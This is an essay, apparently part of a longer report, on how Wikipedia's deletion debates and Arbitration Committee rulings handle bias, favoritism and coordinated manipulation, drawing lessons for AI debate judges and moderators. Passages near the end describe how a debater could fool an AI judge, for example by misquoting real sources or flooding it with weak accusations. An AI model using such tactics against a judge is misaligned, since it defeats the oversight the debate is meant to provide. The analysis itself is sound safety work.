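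To distinguish influence from the effect of article quality, researchers would have to show people the same comments in different orders. They can't do this with old Wikipedia debates, because the participants have already read everything in one order, but they can easily give an AI judge the same debate twice with the speakers swapped.

Winning votes are not necessarily the ones that contributed most. Mayfield and Black had their model update its prediction after every comment, and measured how far each comment moved it:

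$$\text{Forecast shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l} \left| P_{\text{after}}(l) - P_{\text{before}}(l) \right|$$

where $P(l)$ is the predicted probability of outcome $l$. For example, if a comment lowers the probability of deletion from 80 to 55 percent and raises that of keeping the article from 20 to 45 percent, its forecast shift is 0.25.

Across policies, how often the votes citing a policy won was almost uncorrelated with how much they moved the forecast. Votes citing the "snowball clause", which editors use to end a debate early when the result is already obvious, won most often but moved the forecast the least. An AI judge that learned from winning votes would give the most credit to late votes that agree with the majority.

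A judge trained on outcomes might also learn to mark down people who complain about abuse. Links to the civility policy appeared, on average, in the 26th contribution to a debate, and people who cited the rules against personal attacks or gaming the system were usually on the losing side. The records don't show whether their complaints were justified. Editors who posted more than twice in a debate voted for the losing side more than half the time, perhaps because they had weak arguments, or because only contested debates needed so many replies. The judge would count both habits against a participant, even one who had been attacked and was patiently answering objections.

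### Who gets nominated for deletion

Before an administrator can decide a deletion debate, someone must nominate the article. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, studied more than 20,000 biographies nominated for deletion, interviewed editors and attended events where volunteers add missing articles about women. The monthly figures appear in Hickey's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*. Women's share of biographies rose from 16.83 percent in 2017 to 18.25 percent in 2020, but their share of nominations was consistently above 25 percent and reached 41 percent in April 2017. Tripodi also found that women's biographies were more likely than men's to survive the debate, which suggests that more of the nominations of women were mistakes.

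The percentages alone don't show that gender was the reason. Women's share of biographies was rising, so articles about them were probably newer on average, and editors may be quicker to challenge new articles. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) criticizes the designs of earlier studies and looks at timing instead. It found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion faster than men's, but took longer to reach a consensus to delete them. That fits Tripodi's account. The 2025 NPOV guidance, however, describes the results of research on gender and deletion as mixed.

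The debates themselves may also be unequal, at least for academics. Editors commonly judge whether someone deserves an article by how well reputable, independent sources cover them online. In *"Too Soon" to Count?*, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found that this test predicted whether articles about white male academics would survive, but that women and people of color were more likely to have their articles deleted even when their online presence was as strong or stronger. An AI judge trained on these decisions could learn to require more evidence for some people than for others, even if nobody had written such a rule.

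An AI judge that was equally accurate for women and men would still wrongly delete more women's biographies if editors nominated more of them for deletion. Suppose Wikipedia has biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men who all deserve them, and editors nominate 60 of the women's and 30 of the men's. A judge that wrongly deletes 10 percent of the nominated biographies in each group would remove six women's biographies and three men's. An AI moderator that acts only on users' complaints would have the same problem if people report some groups more readily than others.

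## What arbitration outcomes show about who is sanctioned

The Arbitration Committee rules on editors' conduct, whereas deletion debates decide what happens to articles. The committee's rulings name the parties, describe what they did wrong and order sanctions. Researchers have used these rulings to find out which misconduct the arbitrators punish most heavily, and whether editors with powerful friends are punished less for the same misconduct.

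### Which misconduct leads to a ban

Hoffman and Mehra collected all 283 cases that the Committee closed between January 2005 and September 2007. They set aside 15, most of which had ended in a settlement or for lack of evidence. With the help of fourteen students, they recorded what misconduct the arbitrators had found in the other 268 and which sanctions they had ordered. They sorted the misconduct into six classes:

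| Class | Examples | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial conduct | Incivility, harassment, slurs, legal threats, vandalism | 174 |
| Anti-consensus conduct | Edit warring, administrators repeatedly undoing each other's decisions | 125 |
| Editing violations | Breaking the rules on neutrality, sources, copyright or conflicts of interest | 111 |
| Impersonation | Using sockpuppets, or getting outside friends to edit on one's behalf | 75 |
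| Contempt | Evading a block or an earlier ruling, flooding a poll | 26 |
| Article chaos | An article or talk page that has become a battleground | 20 |

A case could fall into several classes, and the average was about two.

The arbitrators most often responded with a caution or probation, which gives administrators more freedom to block the editor later. They could also ban an editor from an article, a whole subject or, most severely, all of Wikipedia, usually for a year.

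Hoffman and Mehra then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each kind of misconduct raises or lowers the odds of a sanction when the others stay the same. For a ban from the whole site, their estimates were

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.40 + 0.96\,A + 0.80\,I - 0.66\,E + \cdots$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a case ends in such a ban. $A$, $I$ and $E$ are 1 if the arbitrators found antisocial conduct, impersonation or editing violations, and 0 if they didn't. The dots stand for the other three classes, none of which had a statistically significant effect.

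In a typical case, the model predicts about a 15 percent chance of a site ban. The chance is about 21 percent if the arbitrators find either antisocial conduct or impersonation, and 38 percent if they find both. It is 6 percent if they find only editing violations.

The minus sign before $E$ means that an editing violation makes a site ban less likely, even in a case that also involves worse behavior. For example, if the chance of a site ban would otherwise be 38 percent, the odds are about 0.61. An editing violation multiplies those odds by $e^{-0.66}$, or about 0.52, which lowers the chance to roughly 24 percent. The arbitrators punish these violations with narrower sanctions, such as a ban from a subject. The predicted chance of a subject ban is about 15 percent without an editing violation and 40 percent with one.

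Hoffman and Mehra rely mainly on these figures to argue that arbitration sorts people more than it settles disputes. The arbitrators "weed in" people who break the editing rules, usually with a warning or a limited ban, and "weed out" those who drive others away. For instance, they banned a user who threatened to disrupt someone's life offline, but assigned a mentor to one who kept creating very short articles, probably in good faith.

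The two law professors compare the editors worth keeping to players in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Many editors want an article to reflect their own views, but prefer a neutral Wikipedia to a ruined one. A warning may persuade these editors to give way, but the arbitrators have to remove anyone who would carry on even if doing so wrecked the site.

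The evidence is stronger for weeding out than for weeding in. The estimated effect of editing violations on site bans is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so it could be due to chance. The regression also analyzes whole cases, so when a case has several parties, the editor who broke the editing rules may not be the one the arbitrators banned.

The six classes also explain only a little of the variation in outcomes. Hoffman and Mehra describe the correlation between misconduct and sanctions as high, but their model of site bans has a pseudo R² of 0.07. This measures how much better the model fits than one based only on the overall rate of bans, where 0 means no better and 1 means a perfect fit. The seriousness of the offense, or the editor's past record or standing, may account for much of the rest.

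Favoritism could also be hidden in the findings, because the arbitrators who chose the sanctions also decided what misconduct had occurred. If they overlooked a friend's insults, their ruling would contain no finding of antisocial conduct, and the lack of a ban would look consistent with the findings.

Standing probably matters to at least some arbitrators. One arbitrator, Steve Dunlop, told Hoffman and Mehra that he looked at "net contributions", meaning whether an editor did enough good work to outweigh the trouble. That test favors people with a long record of edits. Hoffman and Mehra couldn't check whether such people got lighter sanctions. They hadn't recorded how long the parties had been editing because they thought the data would be unreliable.

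### Whether well-connected editors get lighter sanctions

Grisel studied the parties' standing in all 524 cases that the Committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020. He measured social capital by the number of edits each party had made to pages about Wikipedia's policies and governance, and to their talk pages. His interviewees confirmed that people who take part in those debates usually know many other editors.

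The median party had made 1,170 edits to the policy pages and 218 to those pages' talk pages. Grisel ranked the sanctions by severity, from a warning to a site ban, and compared the median edit counts. Editors who received an admonishment, a formal but fairly light reprimand, tended to have high counts, while those banned from a topic or the whole site tended to have low ones.

Warnings, the mildest sanction, don't fit this pattern, because the editors who received them had low counts. Grisel leaves warnings out of the comparison and suggests that established editors rarely need them because they already know the rules. That may be true, but if arbitrators were protecting well-connected editors, many of those editors should have received warnings. Grisel also leaves out the removal of administrators' powers, with better reason, because only administrators can receive that sanction and nearly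 all of them have high counts.

The counts may partly be a result of the sanctions. Grisel took them from XTools, a public statistics tool, and doesn't mention stopping the count at the date of each case. Suppose two editors have each made 500 policy edits when the arbitrators admonish one and permanently ban the other. The admonished editor then makes another 1,000. If the count includes those later edits, it will look as if the better-connected editor got the lighter sanction, even though both had made the same number of policy edits when they were sanctioned.

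The measure also doesn't distinguish friends from enemies. Complaints at noticeboards and statements in arbitration cases are edits to the same group of pages, so an editor with a high count may be popular or constantly in disputes.

Even if the pattern is real, it has the same two possible explanations as Piskorski and Gorbatâi's finding about undone edits. Well-connected editors may behave better, or others may be protecting them. Those others could be arbitrators who value the editors' work, or allies who pressure the arbitrators in large numbers.

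We can't distinguish these possibilities from the medians alone. For example, two committees might each hear cases against 100 well-connected editors and 100 outsiders. The first committee is impartial. In its cases, 20 of the well-connected editors and 60 of the outsiders have committed serious offenses, and it bans all 80 and admonishes everyone else. The second committee favors well-connected editors. In its cases, 60 editors from each group have committed serious offenses, but it only admonishes 40 of the well-connected offenders. Both committees ban 20 well-connected editors and 60 outsiders and admonish the rest, so a table of sanctions and edit counts would look the same for both.

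To detect favoritism, researchers would need to compare editors whose misconduct was equally serious. They could remove the names from the edits in each case, ask several people to rate how serious the misconduct was, and check whether well-connected editors got lighter sanctions than others with the same rating. Neither study did this. Hoffman and Mehra had data on misconduct but not on editors' standing, and Grisel had the reverse.

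### What arbitrators and parties told Grisel

Grisel also interviewed 28 people over nine months, including arbitrators, parties to cases, people who had commented on other people's cases, and longtime editors who knew the system well.

Some arbitrators admitted to being lenient with longtime contributors. One said he didn't care about the politics of a case, but that the Committee gives "longtime contributors more leeway". Another was more inclined to think well of people with a long history of good work. Other editors complained about "unblockables", people so well established that nobody can effectively punish them.

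All the interviewees described factions. Parties have two good opportunities to show how many supporters they have. Other editors can submit preliminary statements early in a case, and later they can comment on proposed decisions on a page called the workshop. Thirty editors made preliminary statements in a case about drug prices. In another case, about an editor called Magioladitis who had set up an automated editing program, eighteen otherwise uninvolved people took sides. Many of them wrote about what they already knew of him, and one praised his "sterling service, for little or no reward".

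Canvassing is against the rules, but experienced editors know how to do it discreetly. A member of a self-described "tight clique" told Grisel that the group kept its conversations off Wikipedia. In one case that reached the Committee, editors of articles on Eastern Europe had coordinated through a secret mailing list. Some people post their statements just before the deadline, so that the accused has no time to reply. Others make so many accusations that nobody could answer them all.

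These interviews are good evidence that leniency and lobbying happen, but they don't show how often either changes a decision. Some of the people who complained had lost their cases and may have found it easier to blame the other side's friends than their own behavior. The arbitrators' admissions are stronger evidence because they reflect badly on the arbitrators' own work.

The Committee sometimes takes away administrators' powers for misusing them. A former arbitrator explained that "we don't want bad cops". But the Committee seldom stops these administrators from editing. Wikipedians call this the Super Mario effect, after the video game character who loses his special powers and carries on as ordinary Mario. An ordinary editor has no powers to lose, so the same behavior may lead to a ban. Being an administrator can also be a disadvantage in arbitration, because people who block others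 make enemies.

### Dispute cancellation

Grisel's explanation is that arbitrators often practice "dispute cancellation", ending a quarrel in the way that does the least damage to the community, even if this means not working out who was at fault. Prominent arbitrators wrote in a guide that the aim of arbitration is to "break the back" of the dispute.

One editor whom the Committee had sanctioned said that when ten people are in a dispute with one, the easiest way to calm things down is to censure the one. Sanctioning either side would end the dispute, but sanctioning all ten could lose Wikipedia ten volunteers and anger their friends, while sanctioning the lone editor would lose it one volunteer at most. This reasoning applies even if the lone editor is the only person who has read the sources.

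Grisel compares this with feudal trials that the philosopher Michel Foucault described. A person accused of murder could clear himself by finding twelve people to swear he was innocent, even if none of them had been at the scene. Their oaths were evidence of his importance rather than of what he had done.

Hoffman and Mehra would probably call many of the same decisions "weeding in." They think the arbitrators are protecting productive work, while Grisel thinks they are mainly protecting social peace. The two explanations are hard to tell apart on Wikipedia because productive editors often have many friends. But if Grisel is right, the number of people on each side should help predict the sanctions even when the misconduct is equally serious. His statistics don't include that number, so this part of his argument depends on the interviews.

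Lack of time may make dispute cancellation more tempting. Konieczny, in *Decision Making in the Self-Evolved Collegiate Court*, found that arbitrators' demographic characteristics made little difference to their decisions. He found some evidence that they avoided conflict, and time constraints mattered much more than in most traditional courts. A few arbitrators had more influence because they were much more active than the rest. A volunteer with tens of thousands of words of evidence to read in the evenings might well pay attention to how many people are on each side, although this study doesn't show that arbitrators do so.

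### Who gets a hearing

Statistics on sanctions leave out the complaints that the Committee refused to hear. Narayan, Smith and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,483 requests for arbitration from 2004 to 2023 in *Conflict and Control*. Grisel counted only 524 decided cases up to mid-2020, so the Committee evidently turned down most requests.

Narayan and colleagues measured each editor's standing by role, time on Wikipedia and number of edits. In their initial findings, the standing of the person who filed a request was associated with how likely the Committee was to accept it. Participants in the Committee's deliberations were also far more experienced than the average editor.

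The association could exist even if arbitrators don't favor people they know, because experienced editors are more likely to have tried the earlier steps and to know what evidence to include. A newcomer with an equally good complaint might present it badly. The newcomer would be left without a remedy whether the cause was favoritism or poor presentation.

Editors of the Spanish Wikipedia elected the first members of their own arbitration committee in January 2007, suspended the committee two years later and voted to abolish it in April 2009. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) examined all 89 requests the committee received. The committee accepted 44 percent of the requests from administrators and dismissed 90 percent of those from everyone else (62 of 69).

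Every member of the Spanish committee was an administrator, and 78 percent of the cases had at least one administrator among the parties. To an ordinary editor with a complaint about an administrator, the committee must have looked biased. But Sefidari and Ortega didn't assess how strong the requests were, so they cannot say how many the committee was wrong to dismiss. The figure for administrators is also based on at most 20 requests.

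Three quarters of the accepted cases went against the person who brought them, and some of these people were warned not to misuse the committee.

Sefidari and Ortega think a more varied committee might have dismissed fewer requests and survived. Some members of the actual committee blamed delays and the narrow range of complaints it could accept. One failed committee isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but its failure does suggest that a judge can lose a community's support by rarely hearing ordinary members' complaints, even if each refusal is justified.

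### Claims of political bias

People have also accused Wikipedia of sanctioning editors for their politics. According to AllSides, a website about media bias, an article in the British magazine *The Critic* found that editors who favored right-leaning perspectives were more likely to be sanctioned in "arbitration enforcement". There, administrators restrict individual editors on subjects that the Arbitration Committee has marked as contentious. The finding is therefore mostly about administrators' decisions rather than the Committee's own rulings.

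AllSides calls the writers American academics. They used pseudonyms, as the personal website srid.ca mentions, so readers cannot check whether they took part in the disputes they counted. This matters because someone has to decide which side each editor is on, and that person's sympathies could affect the result. Having several people classify the editors without knowing who was sanctioned would be safer.

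Even with perfect classification, a higher rate of sanctions for right-leaning editors could mean that administrators were biased or that those editors broke the rules more often. The rules themselves could also cause the imbalance. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales, claims that "partisan blocking happens". He points out that Wikipedia has blacklisted or deprecated several conservative sources, and argues that editors who cite them are more likely to be reverted and blocked. If so, administrators could enforce the sourcing rules evenly and still sanction more conservatives. Whether that was unfair would depend on whether the sources deserved their ratings.

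Studies of how articles are worded don't show whether sanctions are biased. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a report by a conservative think tank, which found that articles were more likely to attach negative sentiment to right-leaning political terms than to left-leaning ones. Biased sanctions could contribute to that, but so could the choice of sources or the volunteers' politics.

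Counting the sanctions on each side doesn't prove much either. In one case, the Committee banned eight editors from articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Six were pro-Palestinian and two were pro-Israel, according to The Forward's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. That split could reflect bias, worse behavior by one side, a larger number of active editors on that side, or chance. Eight coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 29 percent of the time.

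Feminists have made the opposite complaint to conservatives. In *The Wikipedia backlash*, Byfield objected to a draft decision in which the Committee proposed to ban five feminist editors from articles about gender but left their opponents "mostly untouched". The case arose from fighting over the article on Gamergate, a bitter online dispute about feminism and video games. Like the ruling on Israel, the draft shows how easily people can find the imbalance they fear in a single case.

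### What a model trained on these rulings would learn

An AI model trained to predict arbitration rulings would learn the arbitrators' priorities. Arbitrators ban people mainly for making others miserable or using sockpuppets, and are more lenient toward those who break the rules on neutrality and sources. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia that needs volunteers and can repair bad text later. A judge of a debate between two AI systems would need the opposite priorities. A polite debater that misrepresents its sources does more harm than a rude one that quotes them accurately, because the judge may have no other way to find out what the sources contain.

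The model would also learn any favoritism, and would score higher on the usual test of accuracy for doing so. In the earlier example, an imaginary committee let 40 well-connected offenders off with an admonishment. Developers who chose between models by accuracy would pick one that copied this favoritism, because it would match all 200 of the committee's decisions, while a model that applied the same standard to everyone would match only 160.

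Hiding usernames and edit counts would help, but probably not enough. The number of supportive statements would still show who had friends, so the developers would also have to remove those statements, or at least limit them to evidence about the case. The model might also recognize insiders by the way they write, because Wikipedia's rules are so intricate that only experienced editors use them fluently. "Once you learn the way of talking, people listen," one arbitrator told Grisel.

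If the model learned dispute cancellation, people could manipulate it by complaining in groups. Ten accounts that all complained about the same critic could get the critic removed, even if one person owned all ten. A human arbitrator who gives in to a crowd has some justification, because Wikipedia might otherwise lose ten good editors. The judge of a debate between two AI systems has no volunteers to lose, so it has no reason to consider which side would be angrier about the verdict.

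Published rulings can also make a hard case look easy. Hoffman and Mehra found that almost all of the arbitrators' votes were unanimous or close to it. Arbitrators told the researchers that they had worked out their differences in private beforehand to appear united in public. A model trained on those votes would learn to give confident judgments on cases that had divided the arbitrators.

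## Case histories of groups that steered the process

Statistics on sanctions can't show whether five people who agree in public settled their position in private beforehand. Grisel's interviewees described factions that did this, but interviewees rarely provide proof. In four disputes, outsiders found better evidence, such as leaked emails or a line-by-line comparison of articles with the books they cite.

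### The Eastern European mailing list

In 2009, a group of Wikipedia editors who wrote about Eastern Europe faced accusations of coordinating their work on a secret mailing list. According to The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, the accusations rested on leaked archives of the list, which supposedly showed extensive collusion.

The Arbitration Committee deliberated for more than three months. In its closing announcement (*Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 5*), it strongly admonished everyone on the list for coordinating there. It also admonished one member for sharing his account's password. The announcement contains no ruling on whether the group's edits were accurate, and the Committee's own policy wouldn't have allowed one, so some of the members may have been right about the history.

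The Committee banned two members from Wikipedia, one for three months and the other for a year. The first, an administrator, gave up those powers during the case. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2010) lists bans from the topic for eight more. All ten also had to avoid the editor Russavia, except where resolving a dispute required contact.

The arbitrators reminded all editors that a discussion held elsewhere cannot produce a valid consensus on Wikipedia. They warned that private coordination tends to create "a false appearance of neutrality and consensus".

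A judge who read only the talk pages would have had no reason to doubt that appearance. Suppose five editors support a change and three oppose it, but four of the five agreed on their position by email. On the page, the five would appear to have reached the same conclusion separately, when there may be only two independent opinions in favor and three against. A search for sockpuppets wouldn't help, because the four accounts belong to four different people. The shared password creates the opposite problem, since more than one person may be writing under a single name.

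### Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors and administrators. On the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators were accused of using their position to promote a radical-right version of history. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, had its disinformation team investigate and published the team's report, *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment*, in June 2021.

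The investigators concluded that the group had controlled the edition in practice from 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes their finding that the group's members "systematically produced and edited articles" containing "overt historical revisionism". The investigators wrote that the group "appears" to have consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

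Wikipedia's usual remedies did very little. Editors of any language edition can open a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, a site where the different communities discuss shared business. The assessment, quoted in The Signpost (2021), describes the "evident failure" of this route and the lack of an adequate alternative. It also treats that failure as a weakness in the Foundation's own governance. This part is especially credible because organizations don't usually exaggerate their own failures. The Foundation banned one administrator after the investigation, but by then the group had already lost control, after about nine years.

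The group's control probably lasted so long because Wikipedia's procedures depend on an uninvolved person being available to make the final decision. An editor who thinks one administrator has been unfair can normally ask another. If the administrators are friends, the second is likely to agree with the first, and it will look as if two people had considered the complaint independently.

A judge who read the Croatian talk pages would have had trouble seeing any of this. Administrators can block people, and people who are blocked or give up stop adding arguments for a judge to weigh. The remaining discussion can look like a calm community enforcing its consensus. An AI judge trained on those records would do even worse, because it would learn from the group's decisions as if they were examples of good moderation. To notice the problem, it would need to compare the articles with sources the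 group didn't control, such as the work of historians elsewhere.

### The history of the Holocaust in Poland

In February 2023, two historians accused a group of editors of distorting one subject on the English edition, which is much larger than the Croatian one. Unlike the Croatian group, most of these editors had no formal power over the edition. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) named eleven current and former editors and argued that they had played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles did to save Jews, and promoted stereotypes about Jews. Grabowski and Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 related pages, including talk pages, noticeboards and arbitration cases, and interviewed editors. At least two of the eleven had received sanctions in the mailing list case.

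Their best evidence comes from checking articles against the sources they cited. In May 2019, an editor called Tatzref added to "History of the Jews in Poland" that, according to the historian Łukasz Krzyżanowski, "a relatively large number of properties" were returned after the war. Krzyżanowski had written that survivors regained possession of these properties, not ownership, and that most were immediately sold back to Poles.

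An editor called François Robere removed the claim, and an edit war followed. In the edits that Grabowski and Klein list, Robere removed or rewrote the claim five times in three weeks. Three other editors restored it five times between them, and none did so more than three times. Nobody broke the three-revert rule, because the edits were spread over many days. A judge that only counted reverts would have identified Robere, who had read the source correctly, as the worst offender.

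An administrator who stepped in didn't fix the problem either. He removed Krzyżanowski's name to avoid misrepresenting a living person, but left the claim about returned property in place. "Sorry, I don't see the problem," he wrote. Administrators aren't supposed to rule on content, so the system was partly working as designed. But no one could see the problem without reading the rest of a passage in a Polish book.

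A second example involves the NPOV policy itself. In 2012, one of the accused editors wanted the biography of Antony Polonsky, a historian of Polish Jews, to include a hostile letter about him. One history journal had rejected the letter, and another only hosted it on its website. When the biography's creator hesitated, the editor added a banner saying the article's neutrality was disputed. He then suggested what sounded like a compromise, describing Polonsky as belonging to one of two groups of scholars who criticize each other. The creator gave in and added the letter's criticism, and the banner came off. The criticism stayed for seven years. Grabowski and Klein concede that the editor probably knew little about the letter's author, but they say he knew what was in the letter.

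These examples show that the articles misled readers, but they are weaker evidence that all eleven editors intended to mislead. For instance, the article on Poles who rescued Jews claimed that the Germans had executed thousands of people solely for doing so. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number closer to 800, and later historians have lowered it further. But Grabowski and Klein's footnotes trace the claim to an unregistered editor and the person who created the article, neither of whom appears under those names on their list. Grabowski and Klein also report that members of the group had written 67 percent of "History of the Jews in Poland". That figure is a share of the article's characters, including citations, and doesn't measure how much of the text was wrong.

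The historians weren't neutral observers either. Grabowski had already accused Polish nationalists of adding nonsense to Wikipedia, in a 2020 newspaper article, and his own research is part of the wider dispute over Poland's past. That is a reason to check the historians' quotations, which anyone with access to the sources can do, but it doesn't make the quotations wrong. TeBlunthuis reviewed the historians' article in a newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023) and accepted its central finding.

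Konieczny, the sociologist who studied arbitrators' decisions, shares the newsletter's byline but did not write that review. He is also one of the editors Grabowski and Klein accused. He replied to them in the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*, and another accused editor, Volunteer Marek, replied on Substack. PRCHiZ's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), a web page named after the historians' article, links to both replies.

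The Arbitration Committee opened a case soon after the article appeared. It treated manipulating sources as misconduct, which let it address the accusations without deciding what had happened in wartime Poland. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2023), the Committee's findings included both praise for some of the parties' behavior, such as helping others reach consensus on difficult questions, and criticism of other behavior. The Committee banned three editors from the topic: Volunteer Marek and another editor who had restored Tatzref's claim, and Robere, who had removed it. It considered banning someone from all of Wikipedia but decided against it.

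The other editor, My very best wishes, was also told to leave Volunteer Marek and a second party alone, because of what Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* calls "disruptive attempts" to defend them. In a later appeal, My very best wishes admitted to poor judgment but said the two had deserved some support because a banned user had harassed them. People may rally around someone for decent reasons, and a judge who sees only the rallying can't tell whether they did.

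The Committee also created a sourcing restriction and announced its procedure on the Arbitration Committee noticeboard in January 2024. In this topic, once someone removes a source that falls short of academic or similarly high standards, nobody may put it back without first getting consensus. An editor can therefore no longer keep a weak source in an article just by restoring it more often than others remove it. The restriction wouldn't have stopped Tatzref, though, because Krzyżanowski's work is a good source and the problem was how Tatzref quoted it.

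### The Israel–Palestine topic area

Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians draws accusations from both sides. Pirate Wires (2025), an American media company, says its investigation identified about 40 editors who worked together to turn thousands of articles against Israel. In November 2025, Wales said the article "Gaza genocide" failed Wikipedia's standards of neutrality, and 43 organizations, including the Council on American-Islamic Relations, accused him and Sanger of trying to censor it.

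The Arbitration Committee has found private coordination on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In early 2024, it banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee* article. That December, it acted against pro-Palestinian editors. The Jerusalem Post quotes the committee's accusation that they had edited in response to requests made outside Wikipedia and encouraged others to "game" an experience requirement. Editors must have made 500 edits and had an account for 30 days before they can edit articles about the conflict.

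The Committee's largest recent case on the topic, Palestine-Israel articles 5, closed on January 23, 2025. Bri (2024) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5* that the evidence included an analysis of 12 threads from a few months on the talk page of "Zionism", which its author presented as a "microcosm" of the area's problems. The case led to topic bans for six pro-Palestinian editors and two pro-Israel ones. According to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, their misconduct included repeatedly overriding other people's revisions, closing a debate unilaterally to lock in a change, insulting people and misrepresenting sources.

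Pirate Wires presents the bans as punishment for six members of the group it had exposed, and as confirmation that they had coordinated. The Times of Israel's list of misconduct doesn't include coordination, so the bans show that the editors behaved badly but don't prove that they were following a common plan.

Arbitrators disagreed most about one pro-Israel editor. They voted 8 to 6 against banning the editor from Wikipedia outright, as Bri (2025) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*. They settled on a suspended ban, which a complaint within the next 12 months could trigger, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025).

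The case also introduced a "balanced editing restriction", which administrators can place on people who focus disproportionately on the conflict. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of their edits to articles, drafts and the associated talk pages may be on this topic. Unusually, the restriction doesn't require proof of misconduct. It reduces the influence of very persistent editors whether or not they are working together, but it also restricts experts who have good reasons for writing about only one subject.

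In April 2025, the Committee banned two more editors from Wikipedia for misconduct outside the site. It had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a Discord channel where members of Tech for Palestine allegedly organized their editing. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that some editors called the decision "toothless" and thought the Committee had acted slowly.

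The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, argued in *Damage Done* (October 2026) that nobody had reviewed what the banned editors wrote. The ADL found that 91 percent of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place, according to The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026).

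The ADL is a party to the wider dispute. Wikipedia's editors declared it generally unreliable on the conflict in 2024, and Klein accused it of misrepresenting her findings after it cited her work in an earlier report on Wikipedia. Grabowski, her co-author, disagreed with her criticism. The 91 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of an ordinary editor's changes survive. Many of the surviving edits could be accurate or trivial.

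Still, the complaint has merit. When the Arbitration Committee bans someone for misrepresenting sources, it doesn't assign anyone to check the misleading sentences, so they stay until another editor does.

Discord messages and emails do not appear on talk pages, so a judge that read only those pages would have missed most of the evidence of coordination on either side. Even the parties to the 2025 case couldn't see all the evidence, because the Committee was also considering private evidence while the public case ran. The judge could have used the insults and repeated reverts to identify who had misbehaved, but it could not have determined whether the editors on each side had come to the discussion independently.

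### Six routes of manipulation

The four cases, together with the Committee's other statements, suggest six ways to win a dispute without having the better argument.

| Route | What happens | Evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| False headcount | People who have agreed in private look like independent voices | The Committee admonished members of the mailing list for this kind of coordination |
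| Shared work | Several people divide up the reverts or comments, so nobody stands out | Three editors restored the property claim; whether they planned it is unproven |
| Capture of the referees | Members of the group hold the power to block people or settle disputes | The Wikimedia Foundation found this on Croatian Wikipedia |
| Selective sourcing | Someone quotes part of a good source or promotes a bad one | Grabowski and Klein document both |
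| Exhausting opponents | The dispute goes on until the other side gives up | The creator of Polonsky's biography gave way under pressure |
| Baiting | Someone provokes an opponent into breaking a rule | The Committee has condemned it, but these four cases offer little direct evidence |

Baiting is the hardest to document because the provocation may be mild and the reaction obvious. In a December 2009 motion on an unrelated case, the arbitrators reminded editors that baiting is itself disruptive and told administrators to treat it that way. An AI judge that scored each message separately would probably punish the reaction and miss the provocation.

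False headcounts matter less in a debate between two AI systems, where the number of sides is fixed at two. The problem could return if developers replace the single judge with a panel. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake because they had the same training, even without a mailing list to coordinate them. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who have thought about the question separately.

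An AI judge could also be captured without collusion if it and a debater are copies of the same model and accept the same bad arguments. On a forum, the risk is closer to what happened on Croatian Wikipedia. If moderators choose the examples that train an AI judge, a group that controls the moderators also influences the judge, and its influence may last after its members have left.

Selective sourcing is the most serious threat to a debate judge. Tatzref's sentence named a real scholar, quoted real words, and included a citation. The opposing debater can expose such a quotation, as Robere's side did on the talk page, but then the judge has two conflicting accounts of a book. Unless the judge can read the passage, it has to decide which debater sounds more trustworthy. Giving the judge access to the sources would help more than teaching it to recognize a suspicious tone.

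Wearing opponents down should work less well against AI systems, which don't get tired. But debates have length limits, so a debater that makes twenty weak accusations can use up the space its opponent needs for its main argument. A judge that treats an unanswered accusation as a concession would reward this. On forums, where people do tire, a few persistent users can have a large influence. Similar concerns apply to Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia where a small number of users account for many of the suggested edits.

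### Why case histories cannot show how common this is

One well-documented case, such as the one in the Croatian assessment, is enough to show that Wikipedia's open procedures don't always prevent a small group from taking over. But researchers cannot use cases that became famous because somebody exposed them to estimate how often groups manipulate Wikipedia. A leak revealed the mailing list, historians who could read Polish revealed the property claim, and a long dossier revealed the Discord channel. More careful groups may never have been exposed, but thousands of ordinary disputes without secret coordination don't attract historians or newspapers either.

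The cases also rarely show that manipulation changed the result. Members of the mailing list might have won some of their disputes without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need similar discussions in which they were sure nobody had coordinated.

An AI judge can't know how suspicious to be unless it knows how common coordination is. Suppose it looks at 100 groups of editors who agree with one another, and two of the groups have secretly coordinated. The judge catches both, but also wrongly accuses 5 percent of the other 98, or about five groups. About five of its seven accusations would then be false, even though it was right about 95 of the 100 groups. If 50 groups had coordinated, the same judge would make 50 correct accusations and only two or three false ones.

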